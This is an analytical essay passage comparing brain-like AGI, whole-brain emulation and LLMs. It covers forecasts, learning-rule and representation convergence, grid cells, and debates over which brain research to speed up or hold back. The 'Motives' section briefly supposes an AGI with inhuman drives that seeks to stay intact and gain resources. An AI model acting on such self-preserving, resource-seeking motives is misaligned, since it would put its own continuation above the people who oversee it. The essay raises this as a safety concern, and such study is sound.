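Brain-like AGI might also be much cheaper to run than an emulation. The memo cites Joe Carlsmith's central estimate that about 10^15 operations per second would be enough to do the brain's cognitive work. That is 300 to 1,000 times less than the memo's own estimate for an emulation, because an AGI does not have to simulate the biology of each neuron. If Carlsmith is about right, the cost of computing would be a much smaller obstacle to brain-like AGI than it is to emulation.

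Brain-like AGI could therefore arrive before the late 2040s, and completed connectomes are a poor measure of how close it is. A better sign would be an artificial system that used methods from the cortex to learn as quickly and flexibly as an animal, even if nobody had mapped a whole mouse brain.

### Forecasts that point to different winners

In the 2026 revision of his series, Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, but allows that it might take less than five or "maybe more than 25 years, who knows." Such a wide range is hard to use for planning, but it includes dates well before human emulation.

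Byrnes doesn't think LLMs will reach AGI. He points out that people built language, science and a world economy from nothing, and he doesn't believe that billions of today's LLMs could do the same in thousands of years. He also thinks that imitating people can't take LLMs far beyond what people already know. As a more practical example, he says an AGI should be able to found a company and run it for years without human help until it earns a billion dollars a year, and he thinks today's LLMs are nowhere near that.

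Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, also rejects LLMs as a route to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026).

The business example still seems right, but the claim about imitation is now more open to question. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check, and warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. If many of the results are both correct and new, the model has done more than repeat what mathematicians wrote. That would not show that it could build a science from nothing, which is the harder test Byrnes has in mind.

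In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At the four-month rate, 16 hours would become 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work, in two years. That would be in 2028, around the time OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher. This calculation assumes that the trend continues, and the system would still fail at half of the tasks of that length.

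The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. The median expert expects AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, expects it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and they rest on a demanding definition of AGI as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

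LLMs are clearly ahead now, and the shorter forecasts strongly favour them to become the first AGI, unless something has already met the definition. The later forecasts leave far more room for other designs. Twenty years would cover most of Byrnes's range, and Schons's date for human emulation is close to the Institute's medians. The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, and therefore sees almost no overlap between emulation and AGI. Someone who accepts the Institute's dates instead has less reason to dismiss the brain routes, though emulation could still arrive decades after Schons's date.

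## Whether independent inventors would arrive at the brain's methods

LLMs may become the first AGI, or another design may overtake them. Either way, a planner would benefit from knowing whether people who never study a brain tend to arrive at its methods. If they do, safety work on brain-like AGI will be useful whether AGI is copied from the brain or invented independently, and it will matter much less which route is ahead.

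People who say that AI is converging on the brain may mean that engineers and evolution found the same learning rule, the procedure that changes a system after each experience. They may instead mean that brains and AI systems end up with similar internal representations, so that both treat the same things as alike, or that the two end up with similar motives.

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. For example, a postman who learns a city's streets by walking them and a burglar who learns them from an atlas may end up with the same mental map, but they will use it differently.

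### Prediction errors and dopamine

The best-known match between AI and the brain concerns temporal difference (TD) learning, the method that gives an early decision credit for a later reward. It depends on a quantity called the prediction error:

prediction error = reward now + value of the new situation − value of the old situation

Most versions also reduce the value of the new situation slightly, because its rewards lie in the future. If the error is positive, things turned out better than expected, and the learner raises its estimate for the old situation.

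Suppose an animal sees a light, then hears a tone, then gets juice worth 10. The light comes on without warning. The animal's estimates all start at zero, and each error moves an estimate by half its size. These are the prediction errors at each moment.

| Trial | Light | Tone | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| After many trials | 10 | 0 | 0 |
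| After many trials, but no juice comes | 10 | 0 | −10 |

In the first trial only the juice is a surprise, and the animal raises its estimate for the tone to 5. In the second trial the tone itself is a welcome surprise, so the animal starts to value the light that came before it. Eventually only the light is a surprise. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is strongly negative.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who worked on both machine learning and theories of animal learning, developed temporal difference (TD) learning with colleagues in the 1980s. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague matched it to the activity of neurons that release dopamine. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* sets out the standard account, in which brief changes in the firing of midbrain dopamine neurons signal the TD error, which other parts of the brain use to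 update their predictions of reward.

A later match involves distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole range of possible rewards instead of just the average. Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 10 half the time and to nothing otherwise. An ordinary TD learner settles on 5. A predictor that reacts three times as strongly to good surprises as to bad ones settles on 7.5, and one with the opposite bias settles on 2.5. Many predictors with different biases together describe the range.

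Distributional reinforcement learning improves the performance of artificial agents, and Will Dabney and colleagues reported in 2020 that it also fits the activity of dopamine neurons in rodents. According to *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, it explains rodent dopamine better than the classic theory and also explains the responses of single neurons in part of the primate cortex. Those neurons differed in how optimistic their predictions were, and these differences matched how strongly each neuron responded to good and bad surprises, as the theory predicts.

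The match between TD learning and dopamine is less exact than textbook accounts suggest. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* found that dopamine in one region of the striatum compares the reward with only part of the animal's prediction. Suppose an animal expects 3 units of reward on any trial, expects 4 more when it sees a particular picture, and then gets 10. The classic prediction error would be 10 − 7 = 3, whereas a signal that counted only the prediction from the picture would be 10 − 4 = 6.

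A study of mice, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, challenges the theory more directly. It found that the amount a mouse learns from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. A mouse rewarded every ten minutes would learn ten times as much from each reward as one rewarded every minute, so both would have learned the same amount after an hour. Standard models predict instead that more pairings of cue and reward in the same time produce more learning. The study explains its results with a rival theory in which the brain looks back from a reward to find its cause. In that theory, according to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, dopamine signals a causal association rather than a prediction error.

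*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* reports general agreement that prediction errors drive learning, but much controversy about how the brain computes them. So engineers and evolution probably both arrived at learning from prediction errors, but it is less certain that they arrived at the same formula.

### How independent the inventions were

Similarities between AI systems and the brain may not show that independent inventors would arrive at the brain's methods, because AI researchers have been able to copy from the brain since the field began. In the same way, if two students give the same unusual answer in an exam, that is evidence that the answer is a natural one to reach, unless one copied from the other.

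*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) makes the case that AI researchers copied a great deal. It traces deep learning to the artificial neurons of the 1940s and reinforcement learning to research on animals. TD learning, for instance, naturally explains second-order conditioning, in which an animal comes to value a cue because it predicts another cue, as the light predicts the tone in the example above.

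More recent examples from Hassabis and colleagues include dropout, which switches off a random subset of a network's units during training so that the network generalises better. The partly random firing of real neurons motivated this idea. Experience replay, in which a program stores past events and learns from them again later, came from theories of how the hippocampus and cortex work together. It was critical to the program that learned to play Atari games at an expert level. The researchers also credit the brain with inspiring attention mechanisms, which select the information a network should use next. Today's LLMs depend heavily on attention.

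The neuroscientist Samuel Gershman disputes much of this history. In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024), he argues that the brain inspired AI researchers only loosely and that most ideas flowed from AI to neuroscience.

He points out that Sutton and Barto published a major paper on animal conditioning in 1981 and a chapter on the same subject in 1990, using largely the same data. Only the chapter used TD learning. He argues that if the data had been a powerful source of inspiration, they might have found TD learning by 1981. Instead, they spent the years in between working out the structure of the engineering problem, and most of the relevant biology came even later.

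Gershman's other example is the convolutional neural network, which long dominated computer vision. Kunihiko Fukushima based its predecessor on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex of cats. But in these networks, every cell in a layer applies the same filter to a different part of the image, while the cells Hubel and Wiesel recorded differed from one another. The areas of vision they responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across and varied in shape. In one set of 45 cells, 36 responded to only one eye and nine to either.

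The unrealistic assumption that every position uses the same filter turned out to be very useful, because it greatly reduces the number of weights a network has to learn. A 5 by 5 pixel filter has 25 weights. A network that applies this filter at 10,000 positions has to learn only those 25 weights, but it would have to learn 250,000 if each position had its own filter.

This dispute is partly about definitions. Hassabis and colleagues count psychology as neuroscience, so they treat Sutton and Barto's interest in animal conditioning as borrowing from neuroscience. Gershman accepts that conditioning inspired Sutton and Barto in a weak sense. He is more convincing on how much of the finished methods came from biology, because he shows what the engineers had to add or ignore.

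The history of these methods looks a lot like the history of flight. *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* notes that someone who guessed in 1870 that aircraft would resemble birds would have been only partly right. Birds and aircraft both use wings because air behaves the same way for both. But flapping suits an animal powered by muscles, and an engine can turn a propeller instead.

Similarly, an AI developer may keep the parts of the brain's method that the problem demands and replace those that depend on living cells. It is hard to tell in advance which parts are which. This is even harder for the brain than for flight, because people can't see a learning rule by looking at neurons the way they can see gliding by watching a bird. Gershman says that researchers need a theory before they can interpret neural recordings, and that many of neurobiology's best theories came from other fields.

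Neuroscientists were able to recognise a temporal-difference (TD) error in dopamine activity because engineers had already worked out the formula. The match is still evidence of convergence, since the neurons could have turned out to do something else. But nobody is looking for a match with a learning rule that no engineer has thought of, so a list of successful matches will make brains and AI look more alike than they are.

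The two sides disagree about the past, but both think it is useful when engineers invent a method that neuroscientists later find in the brain. Hassabis and colleagues treat such a match as strong support for making the method part of a general AI. Gershman treats it as a good clue, but neither necessary nor sufficient. Distributional learning is a better example than most because its success in artificial agents gave engineers a reason to use it whether or not the brain does.

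### Learning from text

LLMs get most of their knowledge in a way that no brain does. During the first stage of training, the model reads a piece of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the word the human author wrote. If the model gave that word a probability of 20%, its penalty is −ln(0.2), or about 1.6. If training raises the probability to 50%, the penalty falls to about 0.7.

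This kind of feedback contains the right answer, whereas feedback in reinforcement learning only measures how good the result was. A child who touches a hot stove learns that it was a bad idea, but not what to do instead. Children also copy other people, but they choose whom to copy and what for, and they try things out and see what happens. An LLM in its first stage of training takes no actions in the world, so it can't learn from their results.

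The brain also seems to learn by prediction. Neuroscientists use prediction errors to explain perception, the control of movement, and reward. But a brain predicts its own sensory input, which often results from something it has just done, whereas an LLM predicts what somebody else wrote. Developers use rewards in later stages of training, which makes LLMs more like animals in this respect, but by then the LLMs have already learned a great deal by imitation.

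LLMs are evidence that people can build very capable systems without using the brain's way of learning. Whether they are also evidence that people can build AGI without it depends on whether LLMs will reach AGI, which Byrnes doubts.

Independent inventors would probably arrive at something close to the brain's method of learning from rewards, as they have with TD learning and its distributional version. They would not be wholly independent, since anyone trained in machine learning today has learned methods that came partly from studies of animals. There is much less reason to expect them to arrive at the cortex's way of building a model of the world. Neuroscientists don't agree on how the cortex changes its connections as it learns, and nobody yet knows whether it does anything like backpropagation, the procedure developers use to trace a neural network's errors back to the weights that caused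 them.

### Whether networks come to represent the world alike

Two systems with different learning rules could end up with similar representations if both had to describe the same world. Dan Yamins and colleagues provided influential evidence for this in 2014. They reported that networks built to recognise objects also predicted activity in the visual system, and that networks that were better at recognising objects tended to predict this activity better.

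The match is poorer in the early stages of vision. Gershman cites a 2021 study by Zhuang and colleagues in which modern networks matched these stages only slightly better than an untrained network did. They also fell well short of the noise ceiling, the best score any model could get given that neurons don't respond identically each time.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the broader claim that as AI models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data and methods the developers used. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The hypothesis compares pictures and text to those shadows because both reflect the same world.

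They test this by comparing which items each model represents as similar. For a photograph of a beach and its caption, for example, they find the ten photographs that a vision model represents most similarly to the beach, and the ten captions that a language model represents most similarly to its caption. If three of those photographs have their captions among the ten, the score is 0.3. They average this score over all the items.

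Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks also had more similar internal representations. Better language models also had representations more similar to those of vision models, although they had learned only from text. But the similarity score between vision and language models reached only 0.16 out of 1. The score measures how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. With 1,024 items, unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance, so 0.16 is far above chance, but most of the neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

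They suggest three reasons for convergence. A model that has to do many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from, a larger model is more likely to find the best one, and neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument about models that learn which things occur together. In an idealised world, such a model would measure the similarity of two things as:

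similarity = log(how often they occur together / how often they would by chance)

If chairs and tables each appear in 10% of scenes, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they appear together in 4%, their similarity is log 4. A model that learned from perfect descriptions of those scenes would get the same number as one that learned from photographs, because the scenes are the same.

The proof requires each picture or description to preserve everything about the scene. Real captions leave most of it out, and Huh and colleagues accept that models with different information cannot converge completely. In a preliminary test, they found that more detailed captions produced more agreement between models. They also acknowledge that AI researchers often try to make systems resemble people, and this could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

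### What survives better measurement

Several studies from 2026 show that part of the reported convergence came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can score higher on similarity even when they have nothing in common. Models with more numbers in each representation look more alike by chance on many measures. Models with more layers also give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best score, with 144 pairs for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models.

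Their remedy is to shuffle the items, so that the photograph of the beach might go with a caption about a bridge, and see how high the score gets when there is no real match. They then count only the excess:

corrected score = (measured score − chance threshold) / (1 − chance threshold)

Suppose two small models score 0.40 and the threshold is 0.30, while two large ones score 0.50 and the threshold is 0.45. The corrected scores are about 0.14 and 0.09, so the score falls with model size instead of rising. After this correction, most of the convergence disappeared on measures that compare the whole structure. Models still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

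*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. The local test asked only which items were neighbours, while the global tests also depended on distances or other exact quantities. The researchers built a global test that does not compare distances. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network, then counted how many links two models shared. Even after the correction for chance, agreement was robust and generally rose with the models' capacity. When the researchers also required the distances to match, agreement fell and the rise flattened out.

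The agreement is also fairly coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the number of items from 1,024 to millions and found that vision and language models agreed less about each item's few nearest neighbours. With so many items, there may be thousands of beaches, so the models have to agree on much finer details to choose the same neighbours. Agreement held steady when the researchers widened the neighbourhood to 1% of the collection, or 10,000 items out of a million. Agreement between models that used the same kind of data stayed stable with either neighbourhood size.

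Researchers still disagree about what this evidence shows. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", even between models and the human brain, but finds no consensus on what they are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the agreement may be spurious correlation, and that correlations cannot settle what a representation is about. For example, a unit that responds to every dog in a test might represent dogs, or dogs and anything that looks like a dog in poor light.

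Shuffling controls for agreement that arises by chance, so the results of You and colleagues are hard to dismiss as coincidence. But it does not show whether two models group the same pictures together for the same reasons. If their reasons differ, the models could disagree when given something unusual.

### The case of grid cells

Grid cells allow a more detailed test because neuroscientists know a lot about what they do. These neurons are in a region next to the hippocampus, and each fires when an animal is at any of several points in a hexagonal pattern across the floor. They help the animal track its position from its own movements, a task called path integration. Several groups trained artificial networks on this task and reported that units like grid cells appeared. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, also found grid-like behaviour in networks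 that did tasks unrelated to space, though their navigation networks needed "a proper setting of training parameters".

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how much those settings matter. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track a simulated animal in a square arena 2.2 metres wide, varying the type of network, the training method and the format in which the network had to report the animal's position. They counted a network as successful if its error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit passed a lenient test.

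Most of the networks learned the task, but few developed grid-like units. None did when they had to report their position as ordinary coordinates, or through simulated place cells that each responded most strongly at one location and less strongly further away. Grid-like units appeared only when the programmers gave the simulated cells a particular response that included a surrounding zone of inhibition, which real place cells don't have. In one set of 1,086 runs with a closely related response, only one run produced strong grids, and two other runs with the same settings but different random starting points did not.

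Animals have several groups of grid cells, each with a different spacing, and the spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one group to the next. The artificial networks also differed from the brain here, usually producing only one group, with a spacing that depended on a number the programmer had chosen. A follow-up paper, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), suggested that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

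That was part of a long exchange of rebuttals, which Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* They don't think the need for particular settings is a fatal problem, because the brain could have those settings. They consider the unrealistic place cells a more serious problem. But they argue that the literature now largely agrees on why grid cells exist.

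In a simplified example, an animal that used one cell for each of 12 positions along a corridor would need 12 cells. It could instead use seven, split into a group of three and a group of four, with the cells in each group becoming active in turn as the animal walks. Each position then has its own combination of one active cell from each group. Updating is also easy, because at every step activity moves to the next cell in each group.

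According to Dorrell and Whittington, models produce several groups of grid cells when they combine path integration with an accurate code for position and biological limits, such as a penalty for firing and a ban on negative firing rates. Some features remain unexplained, including cells that respond to both position and direction.

The networks that Schaeffer and colleagues trained solved the same problem as the brain but represented space differently. Adding the brain's limits to a network makes it more likely to reach the brain's solution, but an engineer with plenty of memory and electricity has little reason to add them. Independent inventors are therefore more likely to match the brain where its solution comes from the problem itself than where it comes from having to run on cells.

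### Comparing language models with brains

Researchers have made similar claims about language. In a typical study, people listen to a story in a brain scanner, and the researchers give the same story to an LLM. They then fit a formula that predicts the brain activity from the model's internal activity, and test it on parts of the story they didn't use to fit it. The model's "brain score" measures how accurate these predictions are.

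*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) connects these scores with the Platonic hypothesis. If larger and more capable models approach an ideal representation, and brains share it, they should also match brains better. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) tests what happens when that match is reduced. The researchers trained language models to predict brain activity badly while still modelling the same text well. The altered models lost linguistic competence, especially in tasks involving meaning and grammar, and the paper concludes that a match with the brain is crucial for strong performance.

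This experiment is some of the best evidence that a model's match with the brain matters for what the model can do. But a brain listening to a story responds to the words and their meaning. If training removed whatever predicted that response, it would probably remove information about meaning and grammar that any competent system needs, however it processes that information. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that models and brains represent the same information than that they process it the same way.

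*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after comparing language models with the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. The models matched the brain in all three languages. If shared computation explained the match, it should have varied across the models' layers in the same way as their predictions or their compression of information. It followed neither pattern. The study suggests that brain scores mostly reflect stable information about words and their meanings.

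*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) proposes stricter standards for claiming that a model aligns with the brain. The model should account for brain activity better than simpler explanations do, reproduce the pattern of similarities between one person's brain and another's, and match the brain through a specific mechanism. Researchers should also compare its score with how well one brain predicts another. Until a model meets these standards, the paper would call the result a correspondence, not an alignment.

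Capable systems are therefore likely to represent much of the world roughly as brains do, whichever route their builders take. They will probably group things in similar ways, though the details may differ widely. This makes it more plausible that researchers could find human concepts inside an independently invented AGI, but it does not show how the system will use those concepts.

### Motives

None of these studies measured whether an AI system wants what people want. Evidence about learning rules cannot show this either, because the formula for TD learning includes a term for reward but does not specify what counts as a reward. This is consistent with Byrnes's view that a system can learn as humans do and still have inhuman drives.

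The reasons that Huh and colleagues give for convergence don't apply to motives either. If representations converge, they do so because systems learn from their mistakes about the world. A system that believes a closed bridge is open will make bad predictions until it learns otherwise. Wanting to cross the river is not a mistake of that kind, so more data about the river will not change it.

An independently invented AGI could easily share some motives with people because those motives are useful. Byrnes thinks intelligence probably requires curiosity, and staying intact and gaining resources help with almost any goal. Safety researchers worry most about these same motives in a system with no concern for anyone else.

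Social motives are different, because they depend on the conditions in which a species evolved. Wolves and bonobos are both intelligent social mammals, but their social behavior is very different. Engineers might try to imitate evolution by letting many AGIs compete and cooperate in a simulation, and kindness might emerge. But the AGIs would have learned to be kind to one another, and might not be kind to people.

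LLMs could come to behave like people by imitating what people write, but that would result from their training data, not from independent discovery. There is currently no good evidence that engineers who invent AGI on their own will arrive at human sympathy or fairness, even if they arrive at all of the brain's learning methods.

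## Which brain research to speed up and which to hold back

Engineers probably won't discover how human sympathy works without studying the brain, so anyone who wants to build it into an AGI will need neuroscience. But neuroscientists could also discover how the cortex learns, and developers could use that to build an AGI with no sympathy. Byrnes thinks a finished design is equally dangerous whether developers copied it from the brain or invented it independently, but he cares a great deal about which discovery comes first.

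Here, differential technology development would mean speeding up research on human drives and holding back research on the brain's learning methods. That is hard when the same project could advance both.

### Technology coupling

Two technologies are coupled if developing one tends to lead to the other. Bostrom fears that emulation research would lead to neuromorphic AI, and in 2014 he expected this to happen before even a crude emulation was achieved. Eth reports the argument that, because of this coupling, people who think emulation is safer than synthetic AI might still do better to promote synthetic AI.

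Some supporters of emulation welcome the spillover that Bostrom considers dangerous. Schons compares emulations to the laboratory tools that let chemists borrow drugs and materials from nature. He wants to use emulations to study the brain's computational solutions "so that we might deploy them elsewhere".

How far brain emulation research advances other kinds of AI depends on how much people have to understand about the brain before they can emulate it. If they could copy a brain without knowing how it worked, they would learn little that helped anyone build a different kind of AI.

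### Copying a brain without understanding it

Early plans for brain emulation assumed that a brain could be copied without understanding how the whole system works. The 2008 roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute, for example, has a section headed "Little need for whole-system understanding". According to *Everything and More*, a philosophical paper on the prospects of emulation, people have proposed emulation as the most promising way to create human-level AI and even to achieve immortality.

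Byrnes associates the hope of copying the brain without understanding it with Robin Hanson and a researcher known as Davidad, though he warns that he may have misunderstood them. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that the brain's main job is to turn incoming signals into outgoing signals and changes of state. Because evolution made it do this reliably, the parts of a cell that handle signals should be fairly isolated from the rest of the cell. Engineers have already built artificial ears and eyes that work without copying every detail of the organ. Once scientists know how each kind of brain cell handles signals, they can simulate the whole brain cell by cell, because its signal processing is just the sum of what its cells do. Hanson expects scientists to know how every kind of cell does this within a millennium at most, but he doesn't claim that it is close.

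Randal Koene used to hold a similar view. MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014) describes him as a neuroscientist who works on reconstructing neural tissue and founded Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation. In a later podcast interview, he called it "a bit naïve" to think that a good enough scan and knowledge of the basic mechanisms would produce a working brain. Researchers would also have to know that they had collected the right data, converted it correctly and put it into the right model. To check a simulated hippocampus, for example, they would need to know fairly well what a human hippocampus does.

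Koene thinks researchers could emulate a particular person without understanding everything about them, but would need to understand a great deal about human brains in general. Builders of neuromorphic AI need the same knowledge. If he is right, progress on emulation is strongly coupled to progress on neuromorphic AI.

Byrnes is more pessimistic still. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), he contrasts two kinds of program. One is an enormous list of numbered neurons with their properties and connections, and nobody can tell what any part is for. The other consists of readable learning algorithms, with variable names such as "value function", and programmers load one person's memories into them.

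He would prefer the unreadable program, though he doesn't believe it is achievable. People could copy it and speed it up, but random changes would mostly break it. If the program were readable, somebody could give the emulation ten times as many neurons in its cortex and replace its drives with a desire to raise a company's share price.

One of his eight examples is breastfeeding. While young animals suckle, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes, releasing a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. A researcher who starts from what the system does can describe it in a sentence, and a programmer could write code that released a pulse every few minutes during suckling.

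Someone who copies the brain cell by cell has to make the pulses emerge from the properties of the neurons. The neurons keep in time with each other although neither synapses nor electrical junctions link them, and their release of oxytocin within the brain does not depend on firing. After experiments had raised these puzzles, the neuroscientist Gareth Leng and others took another twenty years to solve them. In their 2008 model, the neurons release oxytocin and a second type of chemical from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. The chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue to the neighbouring cells, a route that a map of connections would not show.

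Those researchers knew what behaviour they were trying to reproduce, and the neurons were unusually easy to reach. People copying a brain they didn't understand would usually have neither advantage. If their simulation behaved strangely, they might not know which part was wrong, or whether they had measured the right things.

A laboratory could also miss something important by studying neurons over too short a period. Animals learn to avoid a food if they feel sick a few hours after eating it, but not if they feel sick within minutes. Some neurons in the cortex seem to make this possible through chemical changes that begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste and last for up to eight hours. Researchers who tested how those neurons responded to the previous few seconds of input would get data that made no sense.

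These examples count against Hanson's claim that signals are neatly isolated from the rest of the cell's chemistry. They don't prove that copying without understanding is impossible. Davidad remains hopeful, even though he has worked on uploading the roundworm and nobody has managed it yet, despite the worm having only 302 neurons. The examples also don't show which kind of understanding an emulation needs. A neuroscientist can explain the milk reflex without learning anything about how the cortex learns. But a complete emulation needs a working cortex too, so its makers would probably have to face the question of how it learns eventually.

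Some of Byrnes's readers have suggested avoiding the problem with machine learning. Developers would record a person's brain activity and behaviour, train a network to predict what came next, and then let it run on its own predictions. Byrnes replied that the result would not be that person. If she never thought about her first kiss during the recording, the memory would not be in the data. It is also difficult to record from the regions that deal with hunger and pain, because they are deep in the brain.

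### The case against emulation research

According to the 2026 essay that calls emulation research net harmful, a fully emulated person could become more intelligent by modifying her own program, then help prevent a disaster with AGI. The essay attributes the danger to the partial brain emulations a project would produce before then. These include anything that reproduces some of what makes human brains powerful, even a very accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron. Other developers could take the useful parts, add machine learning and train the result into something capable with no human values. According to the essay, solving almost all of the emulation problem would be great, but solving between 5% and 95% of it would be quite bad, and a project that makes any real progress will probably end up in that range.

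Suppose that full success is worth +100, a partial result is worth −30, and failure to make any progress is worth nothing. These values are only for illustration. A project with a 5% chance of full success and a 60% chance of a partial result has an expected value of:

(0.05 × 100) − (0.60 × 30) = 5 − 18 = −13

With these values, full success would have to be at least 30% as likely as a partial result before the project was worth starting.

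The author expects partial results because some parts of the problem are much easier than others. The surface of the brain is easier to reach than its depths, and electrical signals are easier to measure than changes in gene activity that take hours. Researchers would get no partial results only if they learned almost nothing during the first 95% of the work and then everything at the end.

The essay discusses several ways around this. A project could work in secret, but it would be large and last for years, and knowledge spreads when people change jobs. It could leave out learning and simulate only fast electrical signals, but the emulation could not form new concepts or long-term memories, and the author thinks it would be about as useful as an LLM. Or it could copy the brain without trying to understand it. Even if that worked, people who could copy a whole brain could also copy a piece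 of cortex.

One reader replied that a sensible project would start with fruit flies and mice, and that an emulated mouse would never turn into a runaway superintelligence. The author agreed about the mouse, but pointed out that another developer could take the simulated cortex, multiply it many times and train it.

The same reader thought the leak hardly mattered, because AI companies were making their systems more capable without brain research. The author answered that people who want emulations to get ahead of AI must believe that human brains have some ability that AI lacks. An emulation project would therefore have to put that ability into a computer, where other developers could use it. This answer is good if AI companies would otherwise take a long time to develop that ability. If LLMs reach AGI within a few years, the leak matters much less, but emulation would also come too late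 to help.

Some developers would certainly be interested. The author describes Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist hopes to collect data that will help reveal the brain's "core algorithm". Another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and similar funding. The author grants that if one of these groups had already found the algorithm, an emulation project would have little left to leak, and racing ahead with one might make sense.

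The argument is about what would happen if emulation research went well, so it doesn't depend on how much AI developers have taken from neuroscience so far. The author's impression is that they have taken little, which fits Gershman's account better than that of Hassabis and colleagues. The author is not a neuroscientist and formed these opinions recently. Still, the claim that partial success is more likely than full success seems right for almost any project this difficult. How much other developers would gain from a partial success is much less certain.

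The Foresight Institute is more hopeful, and suggests that emulation could improve our understanding of human nature in a way that makes alignment possible. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo that finds the safety case for emulation weak, objects mainly to the cost. It very roughly estimates that investing $100 million before AGI would reduce existential risk by 0.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars, or about three in a million for the whole investment. Most of that benefit depends on a worldwide moratorium on AI that lasts long enough for emulation to mature.

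### The case for mapping connections

Byrnes mostly agrees with the essay. If he knew only that someone planned to do emulation research, he would guess, with low confidence, that it would do more harm than good. He makes an exception for connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, and certain connectomics projects are among the things he is most enthusiastic about.

Byrnes's reason is that a connectome would reveal different things about the two subsystems. In the cortex, it would mostly show what an animal has learned, as a trained network's weights do. As a snapshot, it gives only indirect evidence of the rule that produced those connections. Scientists have also published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex. Byrnes thinks the cortex runs much the same algorithm throughout, so he doubts that mapping the rest of it would add much to what scientists can already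 learn from a small piece.

The steering subsystem consists of a few thousand small groups of neurons that do particular jobs, such as keeping track of loneliness. Byrnes estimates that researchers carefully describe about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, they will need 300 years if there are 3,000 groups. Researchers could use a connectome to choose which groups to study first, but they would still need theories and experiments to find out which ones produce compassion. They would also need data from people, because Byrnes suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

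This argument depends on his account of the cortex. If cortical areas differ in ways that matter for intelligence, developers might learn something new from a complete map. The essay raises a related possibility, that the human cortex might differ enough from a mouse's to give AI developers new ideas.

The author's main argument concerns projects that aim at a full emulation. The author accepts that a connectome alone would not produce one, but thinks that publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations easier to build, and doubts that funders can tell which projects are safe. Many people have promised a lot of progress on alignment in return for a small advance in AI capabilities, and the author thinks the results have been bad and that grantmakers failed to foresee this. The author compares grantmakers to buyers in a used-car lot, who should go elsewhere if they can't tell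 which car is good, even though the lot probably has one.

Byrnes calls this an overreaction and says people have to evaluate each argument. He would ask whether building AGI requires a given piece of knowledge. If it does, somebody will find it before AGI arrives, and publishing it early only shortens the time available for safety work. Developers don't need to know how human compassion works to build a capable system, so that research may never happen unless someone pushes for it.

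This test is useful, but funders would need to know what AGI requires to apply it, and the author doubts they have that kind of judgement. One of Byrnes's own examples supports this doubt. He describes a researcher who sincerely believes his new kind of AI will be safer, while Byrnes thinks the work brings AGI closer with no benefit to safety. A funder who heard both might not know whom to believe.

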